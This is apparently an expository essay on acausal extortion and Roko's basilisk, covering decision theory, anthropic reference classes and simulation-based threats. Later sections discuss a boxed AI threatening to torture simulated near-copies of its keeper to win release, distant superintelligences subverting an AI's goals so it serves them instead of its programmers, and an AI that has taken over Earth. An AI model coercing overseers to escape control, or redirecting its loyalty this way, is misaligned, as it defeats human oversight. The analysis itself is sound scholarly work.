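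### Why not just pretend?

Even a threatener that can commit itself would prefer not to spend resources on the punishment. Yudkowsky's second objection is that an AI that could influence people this way would want them to believe it will punish them, but would not then do it. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player gets the other to cooperate and then defects. Here, "defecting" means punishing no one, whether they gave in to the threat or refused.

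The illustrative payoffs make the objection more precise. Let *c* be the probability that the target complies if the threatener will really punish a refusal, and let *b* be the probability that it complies if the threatener is bluffing. A committed threatener gains 5 with probability *c* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *c*, while a bluffer simply gains 5 with probability *b*. Commitment is better when

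5(*c* − *b*) > 1 − *c*.

Alice can tell whether Bob is committed or bluffing by reading his code. If she complies only when he is committed, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, and Bob does much better by committing. A target that can't tell the difference complies equally often in both cases, so *c* equals *b* and the left side is zero. The threatener then does better by bluffing unless the target is certain to comply, and a target that understands this has no reason to believe the threat.

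One commenter on a LessWrong post about the basilisk asks why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway, if doing so made them slightly more likely to cooperate. Under the inequality, committing to punish is worthwhile only if the commitment itself raises compliance enough beyond what the target's fear already produces. If a bluff works 20% of the time, for example, real commitment has to raise compliance above 1/3. When someone merely imagines the AI, their fear is the same whether or not it ever punishes anybody, so real commitment doesn't raise their compliance at all.

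But the commenter has a point about how much the threatener loses by punishing. If it loses 0.01 instead of 1, real commitment only has to raise compliance from 20% to about 20.2%. A superintelligent AI with vast resources might well lose that little. The objection therefore depends on the target having practically no ability to distinguish a real threat from a bluff, not on the threatener losing much by punishing.

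### The knowledge a target would need

Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that humans lack this ability. Under TDT, even agents that want to cooperate have to know certain things about each other before they can rely on each other to do so. A blackmailer's target would need similar knowledge, and would have to acquire it to make itself easier to blackmail. He thinks nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried.

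He had said something similar in his angry reply to Roko in 2010. There he told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary details. The warning and the reassurance are consistent. Both assume that the AI's reason to punish someone depends on how well that person can model it. (Yudkowsky also said that he knew of other obstacles, which he wasn't going to discuss in case his reasoning was flawed. Nobody else can weigh those.)

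*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post by LessWrong moderator Raemon for readers worried about acausal threats, relies on the same objection. Raemon says that to make a specific, conditional deal with an AI, a person would have to simulate it in great detail, not just vaguely imagine it, and that he would want at least a planet-sized brain to do this.

### Does modelling have to mean simulating?

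Modeling a distant agent may not require a planet-sized brain. Raemon himself quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents would mostly not bother with simulations. If A simulates B, who is simulating A, the nesting has no natural end. Critch thinks agents would do better to write proofs about each other, which can be short.

One of his examples is a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that two agents keep to some agreement, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose we can prove the following about how the agents work:

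□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

Suppose the two agents keep to the agreement if they can prove that a proof of their keeping to it would imply that they do. Let *x* be the statement that they keep to it. Since *x* trivially implies □*x* → *x*, if *x* is provable then □*x* → *x* is provable too, and the supposition gives us *x*. This proves □*x* → *x*, so applying the supposition again shows that they do keep to the agreement. Neither agent has to run a copy of the other.

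A human can follow this proof without vast computing power, so a lack of computing power can't be the only obstacle. But the proof starts from a fact about how both agents work. Alice could establish such a fact by reading Bob's program, while someone thinking about an AI that nobody has built has no program to read and can only assume the fact. Humans lack information about the particular threatener, and they can't get it by thinking harder.

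### The case that humans are within reach

In April 2026, a LessWrong user called Horosphere argued that the basilisk may work on humans, mostly by replying to the usual objections. In response to the modelling objection, Horosphere says that most of a superintelligent mind has nothing to do with whether it punishes people, so a human needs to understand only the part that makes that decision. Horosphere thinks this part could be as simple as the argument for the basilisk itself. An AI and a human who both work through the argument would then be following the same reasoning.

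Horosphere considers whether the AI could go through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the conclusion. This might work against someone who follows EDT, since the AI would have produced the evidence of a threat without acting on it. Under FDT and similar theories, Horosphere argues, the same reasoning determines what the human should expect and what the AI should do. If the AI can rationally ignore the conclusion, the human was wrong to think the reasoning sound.

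That last step seems right, but it supports the opposing view, because a human who finds the argument convincing may be mistaken, and a mistake about the AI doesn't constrain what the AI does. Similarly, a person who gets a sum wrong doesn't change what either of Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators displays. To be in Alice's position, a human would have to know that the AI reasons as the argument requires, and the argument's simplicity isn't evidence that it does.

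Horosphere also suggests that the AI could use fewer resources to carry out its threat by punishing people in only a random fraction of possible worlds. With the illustrative payoffs, it would have to punish more than one refusal in ten, though a harsher punishment would allow a smaller fraction. Even then, the AI would save resources by bluffing if nobody could tell the difference.

Readers gave the post a score of −8, which doesn't refute it. One commenter complained that the post was about arguments rather than reality, and said it conflated the empirical question of whether anyone is blackmailing particular humans with the decision-theory question of whether a non-human agent could rationally change its behaviour because of such a threat. The commenter specified non-human agents because nobody has a good enough model of humans to answer the second question for them. Horosphere replied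 that some humans certainly do try to appease the basilisk, but claimed only that the chance of a real one isn't negligible.

Another commenter suggested studying the question with a computer program that reasons its way into believing in the threat, so that every step could be inspected. The commenter also objected that Horosphere seemed to want proof that the threat was impossible, when a terrible outcome also has to be likely enough to matter. Horosphere replied that a very strong counterargument would be enough, but that nobody had provided one. The suggestion is more useful than the objection, because writing the program would require stating exactly what the target knows about the threatener and how it learned this, which is where Horosphere's argument is weakest.

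An older attempt to avoid the modelling problem changes who makes the threat. The questioner in *Is acausal extortion possible?* accepts that humans can't model a superintelligence, but imagines an alien of more ordinary intelligence that controls an obedient superintelligence. The alien has its AI simulate people who foresee this scenario and torture the simulations if they refuse some demand. The human has to model only the alien, which should be much easier.

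A human may find it easier to understand how such an alien would think in general, but would still have no information about any particular alien. The alien also has the same reason to bluff, because nobody on Earth would behave any differently if it told its AI not to run the simulations. The possible copies don't solve this problem, because the human has no good reason to believe they exist.

### Moved by an imaginary threat

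A human can still be influenced, since an agent can comply with a threat that nobody is making. Horosphere writes that they are unwilling to contribute to AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) because of the basilisk. If so, the idea has affected someone's plans without any evidence that a threatener exists.

But this sort of influence gives a future AI no reason to punish anyone. A person who acts out of fear of an imagined AI would act the same way whatever the real one did, so *c* and *b* are equal again. So the modelling requirement is best understood as a condition on threats that the threatener has a reason to carry out. A human who doesn't meet it can still be frightened into complying.

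Some readers become seriously distressed by the idea. Raemon reports that LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about it about once a month, and that further explanation rarely helps because the person starts worrying about a case it didn't cover. He advises finding something else to think about, looking after sleep and exercise, and talking to friends or a therapist, and he suggests seeing a psychiatrist if the worry is intrusive and persistent. He also points out that if thinking about such threats really were dangerous, that would be a reason to stop, and if it isn't, the worry is wasted. He knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

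### When the target is another AI

Humans lack the information and ability to model a distant threatener well, but other agents may have both. A commenter on Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once people have developed advanced AI, whether or not it shares their values. An AI might be able to model distant threateners well enough that the reassurance given to humans wouldn't apply to it.

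Despite his objections, Yudkowsky allows that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might manage to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with confidence, if both were strongly motivated to. The same knowledge would let one of them tell whether the other's threat was real. Unlike humans, artificial agents could also have source code that another agent might obtain and read, as the researcher does in Counterfactual Blackmail. For an acausal threat to work as it does on Alice, the target would also need comparable knowledge of the threatener.

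But greater ability doesn't automatically put an agent at risk. Alice is open to Bob's threat because she has read his code, but an agent that could model a threatener might decide not to. Horosphere guesses that a being much more intelligent than a human would have ways to avoid thinking about many such threats before it became entangled in them. An agent that did model the threatener could still have a policy of refusing, and a threatener that knew this might see no point in threatening it.

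## How is the class of possible targets defined?

One version of Roko's threat applied to potential donors, another to people who had studied the argument, and the widest to anyone who had heard of the future AI. The literature suggests at least four rules for deciding who is under threat. The target class might consist of agents in the same subjective state, agents running the same decision procedure, agents whose choices are correlated, or agents who fit a description the threatener can use.

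These rules group the same agents differently. The table shows who would be in Dr. Evil's class at the moment he reads the PDF's message. The description in the last column is "has read the message".

| | Same subjective state | Same decision procedure | Correlated choices | Fits the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dup | In | In | In | In |
| A duplicate that feels the same but would surrender whatever happened | In | Out | Out | In |
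| An alien that reasons exactly as he does about an equivalent threat | Out | In | In | Out |
| An old schoolfriend who usually decides as he does | Out | Out | In | Out |
| The clerk who typed the message | Out | Out | Out | In |

Readers can easily overlook how much the rules differ in which agents they include, because thought experiments tend to use exact copies like Dup, who qualifies under every rule.

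### What an agent can tell about itself

In Elga's case, whether Dr. Evil and Dup belong to the same class depends on what they can notice about themselves. *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), divides each observer's life into brief "observer-moments" and counts two of them as subjectively indistinguishable if the observer in each cannot tell which of the two it is. Two moments fail this test if one includes a pain in the toe and the other a pain in the finger.

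Because the test applies to moments, an agent can join the class by reading a message and leave it by noticing a discrepancy. One duplicate can also count several times. Suppose the message says that the PDF will make Dup relive the same ten minutes nine times, with no memory of the earlier rounds. Under INDIFFERENCE, Dr. Evil should then have a credence of 9/10 that he is Dup, just as if there were nine duplicates.

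It is less clear what a machine has to do for a round to count. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) assumes that computer simulations of an observer belong in the same class as the original. It then considers whether the class also includes a computer that merely replays an earlier simulation, a magnetic tape that stores the simulation without running it, or even an abstract mathematical function. If a tape counted, a threatener could add members by storing simulations without paying to run them. If a mathematical function counted, the class would include members that nobody had made or could harm.

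### The reference class problem

INDIFFERENCE applies to copies that an agent already believes exist. To judge whether copies exist at all, the agent may also need to ask how likely its own experiences would be if they did. Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observers in its reference class. Philosophers disagree about who belongs in that class (the reference class problem). The reference class can differ from the target class, since it can include people whom nobody is threatening.

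The choice of class can decide whether a threat works. Suppose the PDF truthfully announces that it rolled a ten-sided die and made four duplicates of Dr. Evil if the die landed on 1, and none otherwise. Any duplicates read the same announcement, and the PDF will torture those that refuse to surrender. Whatever the roll, five philosophers work for the PDF, and they know they aren't Dr. Evil.

If the reference class contains only observers in Dr. Evil's state, all its members have his experiences whether or not there are duplicates. He therefore learns nothing about the die from having those experiences. His credence that duplicates exist stays at 1/10, and his credence that he is one of them is 1/10 × 4/5, or 8%.

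Now put the five philosophers in the reference class too. If there are duplicates, 5 of its 10 members have Dr. Evil's experiences, and if there are none, only 1 of its 6 members does. By Bayes' theorem, his credence that duplicates exist is

(1/10 × 5/10) / (1/10 × 5/10 + 9/10 × 1/6) = 0.05/0.20 = 1/4,

so his credence that he is one of them is 1/4 × 4/5, or 20%.

| Reference class | Credence that duplicates exist | Credence that he is a duplicate |
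|---|---|---|
| Only observers in his state | 10% | 8% |
| Those observers and the five philosophers | 25% | 20% |
| Those observers and a vast number of other people | about 36% | about 29% |

With the payoffs used earlier, Dr. Evil should surrender if his credence that he is a duplicate exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. So he should refuse if he uses the narrowest class and surrender if he uses either of the other two, even though the die, the message and the punishment are the same in each case.

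A wider reference class can work against the threatener. In a version of the case without the philosophers, the PDF would create 95 other simulated people along with the four duplicates. If Dr. Evil includes those 95 in his reference class, only 5 of its 100 members have his experiences when there are duplicates, while he is the only member when there are none. His credence that he is a duplicate then falls below half a percent.

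Bostrom discusses a similar shift in a case called Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one black-bearded and one white-bearded observer if it lands heads, or only a black-bearded one if it lands tails. Each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. An observer who has just seen that his beard is black should have a credence in heads of 1/3 if his reference class contains every observer-moment in the experiment, but 1/2 if it contains only observer-moments in which the observer knows he has a black beard.

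Bostrom rejects the option of always using the narrowest class. In another of his examples, there are three rooms with one observer in each. On one theory, two observers have black beards and one has a white beard. On a rival theory, one has a black beard and two have white beards. An observer who sees he has a black beard should favour the first theory, and if all three observers are in his reference class, his credence in it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With the narrowest class it stays at 1/2, because everyone in that class has a black beard on either theory. Bostrom thinks the same mistake would stop cosmologists from testing theories of a very large universe, in which at least a few deluded observers would make almost any given observation.

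So the class must sometimes include people whose experiences differ from the agent's, but Bostrom doesn't say exactly which people. He lets the class vary with the agent's situation and accepts that rational people may disagree about it. Two equally rational Dr. Evils could therefore respond differently to hearing about the same roll of the die.

The self-indication assumption (SIA), the main rival to SSA, avoids this difficulty. Under SIA, an observer reasons as if it were picked at random from all the observers that, for all it knows, might exist. In the die case, this gives the 29% in the bottom row whatever reference class Dr. Evil prefers. But SIA favours hypotheses merely because they imply more observers, which Bostrom finds unacceptable. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* describes another approach that doesn't use Bostrom's reference classes.

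Armstrong (2011) offers a different explanation in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. A fair coin determines whether there will be one copy of an agent (heads) or two (tails), and each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong works out what the agent should pay without assigning any probability to being a particular copy. If the agent cares about the average gain among its copies, it should pay up to 50p. If the average also includes one other person, it should pay up to £4/7, or about 57p. As more people are included, the maximum approaches 67p, which is what someone using SIA would pay.

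On this account, widening the reference class has much the same effect as widening the group of people whose welfare the agent averages. Adlam's view that credences about one's identity encode one's practical goals supports a similar conclusion. If that is right, there may be no further fact about which class Dr. Evil should use, and someone threatening him would need to know whom he cares about.

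### Agents running the same procedure

A threatener that relies on prediction needs a model whose output matches the target's choice, but it doesn't need the target to be unsure of its own identity. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection between the model and the target in terms of subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function, even if neither affects the other.

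A class defined this way can include a twin, a simulation, a predictor's mental model of the agent, and an alien whose species independently arrived at the same theory of choice. Coincidental similarity isn't enough for membership. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one wouldn't change the colour of the Tokyo one.

Two agents can follow the same decision theory without belonging to the same class. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as taking in beliefs and goals and selecting an action, so Dr. Evil and a saint who both follow FDT will usually act differently. An agent can also belong to a class without following FDT. If a threatener simulates a CDT agent, the simulation computes the same function as the agent, although the agent ignores this when it chooses. When *Slate* said the basilisk was dangerous only to people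 committed to TDT, it was describing who might respond to such a threat, not whom an AI could model.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that there is no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then negates it. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, both calculators do the same thing and only the notation differs. He thinks nothing in the machines settles which algorithm the foreign one runs. A loose enough standard for counting algorithms as the same might even imply that part of the American economy was running the agent's algorithm.

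MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in a predictor shouldn't change what it is rational to do. He considers a series of cases that begins with something like the smoking lesion and gradually moves toward an intelligent predictor. At some point in the series, FDT has to start treating the correlation as relevant, and he finds it implausible that there is such a point. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that dependence comes in degrees, since they say an imperfect model weakens it without eliminating it. But they would still have to explain how to measure the degree.

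FDT lacks a theory of what follows from a logically impossible supposition about the agent's procedure, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge and Kocurek takes up in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Without such a theory, the boundary of the class of possible targets isn't fixed. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. That supposition isn't impossible, but it seems to allow for threateners who consider only what kind of agent a target is, without modelling any particular agent.

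These objections matter most when a threatener models its target crudely. If the threatener runs a complete simulation of the target, it is natural to say that both run the same procedure, and the foreign calculator example gives little reason to act on another interpretation. If the threatener uses a rough psychological profile, the target may be unable to tell whether the profile counts as a model under FDT.

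### Correlated choices

An EDT agent only has to ask whether its choice would be evidence about how the threatener treats it, not whether anyone is running its algorithm. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, so a predictor who knows only a player's nationality can do better than chance. This predictor isn't computing anyone's decision procedure, and MacAskill thinks an FDT agent would dismiss the correlation as merely statistical.

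The correlation can matter to an EDT agent, but only while the agent doesn't know which group it belongs to. Suppose a threatener finds that 80% of Scots comply with its threats and 80% of the English refuse. It therefore punishes every English person, whatever they do, and leaves the Scots alone. As before, the target loses 1 by complying and 10 if punished. A woman who has forgotten her nationality thinks she is equally likely to be English or Scottish. If she refuses, there is an 80% chance that she is English, so her expected loss is 8. If she complies, the chance is 20%, so her expected loss is 3 (the 1, plus 20% of 10). Complying is therefore better by EDT's standard.

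Then she finds her passport. If she is English, she loses 10 by refusing and 11 by complying. If she is Scottish, she loses nothing by refusing and 1 by complying. Either way she should refuse, because the threatener looks only at nationality and her choice no longer gives her any evidence about hers.

Membership in this class therefore depends on what the target believes. Someone who knows how the threatener sorts people, and which group she is in, can leave the class. More knowledge makes the target safer here, whereas Alice was exposed to Bob's threat because she knew so much about him.

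Agents can sometimes also create a correlation. Armstrong defines a *linking* between two agents as a restriction on which pairs of decisions they could reach. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who believed in it would make decisions that make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, "We will decide alike" can be self-confirming, because two players who believe it will both cooperate, but "We will decide differently" isn't, because two players who believe it will both defect and so decide alike. Agents that are willing to adopt self-confirming linkings may therefore belong in the same class even if they weren't strongly correlated beforehand.

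### Near-copies

A near-copy resembles the target in most respects but differs in some way that could affect its decision. Armstrong's coupon example shows that two such agents can be linked for some choices and not for others. He supposes that each agent has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than it is worth, perhaps because the agent likes the colour. If the price is below 67p or above 72p, the agents can safely assume they will decide alike. Between those prices, making that assumption doesn't guarantee that it is true.

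Something similar can happen with threats. Suppose Dr. Evil has a near-copy who would lose 3 instead of 1 by surrendering if he turned out to be the original. Dr. Evil surrenders when his credence that he is a duplicate is above 1/11, or about 9%, while the near-copy surrenders only when his is above 3/13, or about 23%. At a shared credence of 5% both refuse, and at 50% both surrender, but at 15% only Dr. Evil surrenders. How well a near-copy's choice predicts the original's therefore depends on how close the decision is, as well as on how alike they are.

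In an online discussion of the boxed AI's threat, a commenter supposed that the AI might simulate people who are very like the keeper but would not shut it down. In a simplified version, the real keeper always refuses to release the AI, and a million near-copies would always release it. The AI threatens to torture the near-copies if the real keeper refuses. Until he acts, he may be unable to tell whether he is one of them, since they might share even his memories of refusing in the past.

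The keeper might fear that he is one of the near-copies. If he is, his choice doesn't affect whether the AI tortures him, because that depends on what the real keeper does. If he is the real keeper, the AI can't torture him. This fear therefore gives a CDT agent no reason to release the AI. An EDT agent has even less reason to, because only the real keeper refuses, so by refusing he would learn that he was safe. The near-copies don't run the procedure that determines whether the torture happens, so under FDT they give him no special reason to release the AI.

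If the AI punishes each near-copy for its own refusal, as in the PDF's example of Dup, a CDT agent's choice depends on what he believes at the start. The near-copies all comply, so the AI never tortures anyone. Yet an agent who starts out thinking he is probably a near-copy will comply, because refusing would cause his torture if he were one. If he starts out sure that he will refuse, he can infer that he is the real keeper and refuse without risk. Each expectation supports itself, and CDT alone doesn't tell him which to start with.

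Compassion gives the keeper a much simpler reason to release the AI. If the AI would really torture a million simulated beings, anyone who cares about them has a reason to prevent it, whether they resemble the keeper or are strangers. On the illustrative payoffs, where releasing the AI loses the keeper only 1, he should release it if he gives each simulated being's suffering more than a ten-millionth of the weight he gives his own. In reality, releasing a machine that threatens to torture people could do far greater harm to everyone else. The commenter thought the threat was itself a very good reason to keep the AI in its box.

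An AI might threaten to punish a near-copy of its keeper for what the real keeper does, even though the near-copy would choose differently. This gives the keeper a reason to comply out of compassion, if he cares about such beings, but not out of fear for himself. A wholly selfish keeper who understood this could ignore the threat, while a kind one might be moved by it even if he were certain that he was the original.

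### Agents who fit a description

A threatener may know nothing about its targets except that they fit some description, such as "people who knew about existential risk and had money to give". The class then depends on what the threatener can find out and chooses to use. How it could find a usable description of agents it has never met is a separate problem. Members of the class need not share anyone's experiences or reasoning, or know that the description exists. Often, some would comply with the threat and others would refuse.

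Suppose that the threatener can't tell in advance which members are which. It threatens all of them, sees afterwards what each one did, and punishes every refuser. With the illustrative payoffs, it gains 5 from each member who complies and loses 1 on each member who refuses. If a share *s* complies, its average gain per member is

5*s* − (1 − *s*) = 6*s* − 1,

which is positive only when *s* is above 1/6. The same threshold applied earlier to a single target that complied with a certain probability. To a threatener that can't tell the members apart, each member is a target of that kind.

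In a class of 100 with 30 compliers, the threatener gains 150 and loses 70, leaving it 80 better off than if it had made no threat. With 10 compliers, it gains 50 and loses 90, leaving it 40 worse off. The threat becomes profitable at 17 compliers, where the net gain is 2; at 16, there is a net loss of 4. If the members couldn't distinguish a commitment from a bluff, the threatener would still do better by bluffing.

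The class with 30 compliers also contains 70 refusers, and the threatener punishes all 70. It would have had no reason to threaten a refuser it could recognise beforehand. Refusers can therefore be threatened because other people who fit the same description would give in. If the threatener loses 0.01 instead of 1 for each refuser it punishes, it gains from the threat as long as more than one member in 501 complies, so it could profitably threaten a class made up almost entirely of refusers.

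These figures hold only if the threatener eventually finds out who refused. If it can't, it might punish the whole class unless enough members comply. But then a selfish CDT agent in a large class would refuse, because by complying it would lose 1 for certain and probably make no difference to whether the punishment happens.

A better description can make an unprofitable threat profitable. In the class with 10 compliers, threatening everyone loses 40. Suppose the threatener discovers a trait that 20 of the members have, and that 8 of those 20 would comply, compared with only 2 of the other 80. Threatening just the 20 gains 40 and loses 12, for a net gain of 28, while threatening the other 80 would lose 68. The threatener would then threaten the 12 refusers who share the trait with the 8 compliers, but not the 78 refusers without it.

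## Can a threatener and a target that have never met single each other out?

Roko's future AI would have lived on the same planet as the people it threatened, some time after them, so it could have looked up which of them knew about existential risk and which had money. A threatener in an unreachable part of the universe and the people here have no records of each other.

### What a stranger can know

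Armstrong discusses this situation in his series of posts *Acausal trade*. A distant agent may have estimated the universe's initial conditions and the chance of life evolving, and may have run some simulations. That gives it statistics about the agents that exist elsewhere but no information about any one of them, and an agent of a very unusual kind has no way to make itself known.

Armstrong concludes that unusual agents gain less from acausal trade than common ones do, and are under less pressure to take part. He imagines a group of humans with the same goals, one of whom will take charge of everything. By coincidence, the person chosen makes decisions in a way unrelated to how the others do. Distant agents base their treatment of humanity on how humans usually decide, so this person can abandon humanity's side of a bargain without affecting what the distant agents do. The same person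 could ignore a distant threat if the threatener was relying on statistics about humans. But humans couldn't exploit this by agreeing to appoint someone unusual, because distant agents could anticipate that agreement.

An unusual agent may be easier for others of its kind to find. Such an agent can infer from its own existence that agents like it are probably more common than they would otherwise seem. Only agents of that kind have this evidence, so Armstrong expects them to trade mostly with each other. If he is right, an acausal threat to an unusual agent would most likely come from another agent of the same kind.

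### Dividing up a trillion simulations

A threatener that relies on copies has to decide whom to copy. Suppose it can run a trillion simulations, and its possible targets differ in 20 yes-or-no facts it doesn't know. Each missing fact, or bit, doubles the number of candidates, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million. If it divides its simulations evenly, each candidate gets about 950,000 copies. With 40 missing bits, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, and each gets 0.9 of a copy on average.

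A threat may still work if the threatener makes fewer than one copy per possible target. A target in Dr. Evil's position is sure that an original like itself exists. If it faces the illustrative payoffs, it should give in when the chance that it has a copy is above 2/11, or about 18%. If the threatener copies no target more than once, that chance is about 91% with 40 missing bits and 23% with 42. With 43 it is 11%, so the target should refuse. With 60 it is less than one in a million.

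A stranger would probably need far more than 43 bits to threaten one particular human this way. Random sorting of chromosomes alone lets one couple conceive about 2⁴⁶ genetically different children, and a trillion simulations would cover about one in seventy of them. The threatener would also have to identify the right couple.

### Changing an AI's most probable environment

A threatener doesn't need exact copies if the target can't tell itself apart from approximate ones. Yudkowsky uses this idea in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains topics in AI alignment. He discusses AIs whose goals refer to the causes of what they perceive. For example, designers might build an AI to infer who its programmers are from the keystrokes it receives, and then do what those people really want. A distant superintelligence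 could simulate many similar AIs. If the AI on Earth came to believe it was probably one of them, it would also believe that the superintelligence was causing the keystrokes, and might serve the superintelligence instead of its programmers.

The AI changes its behaviour because it has a new belief about whom it is supposed to serve, which doesn't require a threat of punishment. The superintelligence could add a threat by harming the simulated AIs that disobeyed, giving it a second way to influence the original AI.

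Yudkowsky expects the manipulation to work by default under three assumptions. First, when the local AI reasons about what causes its perceptions, it allows that it may be a simulation. Second, it thinks that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens in our part of the universe and follow a decision theory like FDT. Third, changing its beliefs about its surroundings can subvert its goals. A decision theory like FDT gives the superintelligence its reason to run the simulations, much as Bob had a reason to punish Alice. The superintelligence would rather bluff, but an AI that could predict it well enough would detect the bluff.

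A superintelligence needs few of its resources to simulate an AI at an early stage, and in return it might gain control of everything that the AI goes on to control, so the effort would hardly deter it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees in the discussion below the Arbital entry. He thinks an AI that is 99.999% confident it is in a simulation has failed to learn from experience. It will keep making predictions on that basis, and by the hundredth wrong prediction it should have learned that it isn't in a simulation. Yudkowsky replies that the belief might not be an error. If the AI is good at predicting distant superintelligences, they have a reason to run the simulations, and most AIs in its position will be simulations.

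A faithful simulation would also include the hundred failed predictions, so they don't help the AI tell whether it is the original or a copy, just as Dr. Evil's childhood memories don't help him. Christiano's remedy might still suit the designers, because they need the original to trust its record and don't mind if a copy elsewhere is wrong to trust its own.

### An offer from a successful future

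People have also proposed using simulations to protect humanity. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 message board that a friendly AI could use them to influence an unfriendly one. David Matolcsi developed the idea in 2024 in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

Matolcsi supposes that in some possible futures humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human values and comes to control much of the universe. People in such a future would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If an AI took over one of these societies but left the humans unharmed and altered its own code so that it would never harm them, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. The AI would have to alter its code before it became intelligent enough to find out whether it was in a simulation.

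Suppose an AI takes over the real Earth but can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips, sparing humanity means losing one planet if it is in the real world and gaining ten if it is in a simulation. It should spare humanity if its credence that it is in a simulation is above 1/11, the same threshold as Dr. Evil's.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post doubts that people today can make a commitment that binds their descendants. Another replies that the AI won't know whether the descendants will keep the promise either, and might put the chance at 50%. At 50%, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6, and the AI may still have good reason to spare everyone.

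The proposal is mainly an offer, because if the simulators weren't trying to influence anyone, they wouldn't run the simulations and the paperclip maximiser would get no extra planets. Matolcsi wants an AI to be glad it existed even if it refuses the offer, and he would usually let it keep a server to run on. He says one of his reasons is to prevent the arrangement from counting as a threat.

The simulation could count as a threat to an AI with different goals. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on Counterfactual Blackmail, raised this case in the discussion of the post. Suppose an AI cares about the experiences of all its instances, weighted by how many instances have each experience. Creating simulated instances that fare badly if they refuse makes things worse for such an AI, and the simulators would have no reason to create them if they knew it would refuse. Soares calls this a "technical-threat"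 and expects any sane AI to ignore it. The classification seems right, but whether ignoring the threat is rational depends on the case for a general policy of refusal.

Soares also thinks the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that cares about the world outside them. The paperclip maximiser wants the most paperclips overall, so it needs to know only how many planets the simulators will give it and how likely such simulators are to exist. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that follows UDT, but he thinks the first AI to take over might reason more like a CDT agent, as he believes many humans do. The number of simulations would then matter because it affects which individual the AI thinks it is.

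### The missing bits

Soares also doubted that the simulators could find the right AIs to reward. He assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches where events turn out differently. Survivors in one branch would have to work out which civilisations had died in others. They could easily invent a plausible civilisation, but it might never have existed in any branch. Soares compares this to a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. Someone who measures its temperature and pressure can describe a plausible arrangement of its particles, but that arrangement will almost never be one that could be traced back to the corner.

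He guessed that the survivors might be missing at least 50 bits, and quite possibly 1,000. If only one branch in a billion survived, that would add the equivalent of another 30 bits. He estimated that anyone at a disadvantage of more than about 75 bits couldn't obtain a single star for the dead even by giving up an entire universe.

This argument leaves out what the AI knows about itself. Suppose a million kinds of AI are conceivable, but only 1,000 kinds arise naturally, with one AI of each. The simulators don't know which kinds these are, so they run 2,000 simulations of kinds picked at random from the million. On average, only two of the simulations match an AI that arises naturally. But an AI that can't tell whether its kind arises naturally knows only that it is one of 3,000 AIs, 2,000 of them in simulations, so it should give a credence of 2/3 to being in a simulation. This holds even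 for an AI that did arise naturally, although the simulators have almost certainly never simulated its kind.

But an AI that can work out that its kind is one of the natural 1,000 should have a credence of about 0.2% that it is in a simulation, because there are on average 0.002 simulations for each original of its kind. The bits that the simulators are missing protect a target only if the target has them. The target in the example of the trillion simulations had them, because it was sure that an original like itself existed.

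Soares conceded the point while he and Matolcsi were settling the terms of a bet about it, calling his own argument that the simulators couldn't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". Matolcsi had also persuaded him that the simulators might not have to guess, because they could look for living aliens about to launch a dangerous AI, hide from it, and treat that AI as their simulated one.

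A commenter called dxu objected that an ideal reasoner could work out which histories are physically likely, and that almost none of the simulated ones would match them, so an AI in a real history could conclude that it wasn't in a simulation. Soares agreed that this makes it hard to fool a superintelligence, but thought the objection hardly mattered if the simulators could use real aliens. An AI that has only just taken over is in a weaker position than dxu's ideal reasoner, which explains why Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself early.

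A threatener could exploit the same uncertainty. It doesn't have to find a particular target, or even know that one exists, as long as it simulates a population that real targets can't distinguish from their own. A threat might also take fewer resources than Matolcsi's offer, because a threatener has to carry out a punishment only when a simulated AI refuses, whereas his simulators owe ten planets to every simulated AI that agrees.

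But unlike a stranger, Matolcsi's simulators descend from people much like the ones the AI can see around it, so it can guess what they want by studying humans. He hopes that it will read his post and take it as evidence of what its simulators would reward. He admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different goals, that it ignores them all, but he doubts that many would seem as likely to it as a successful humanity. Having so many possible candidates is a much more serious problem for a threatener with no connection to Earth.

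### TOM and EGBERT

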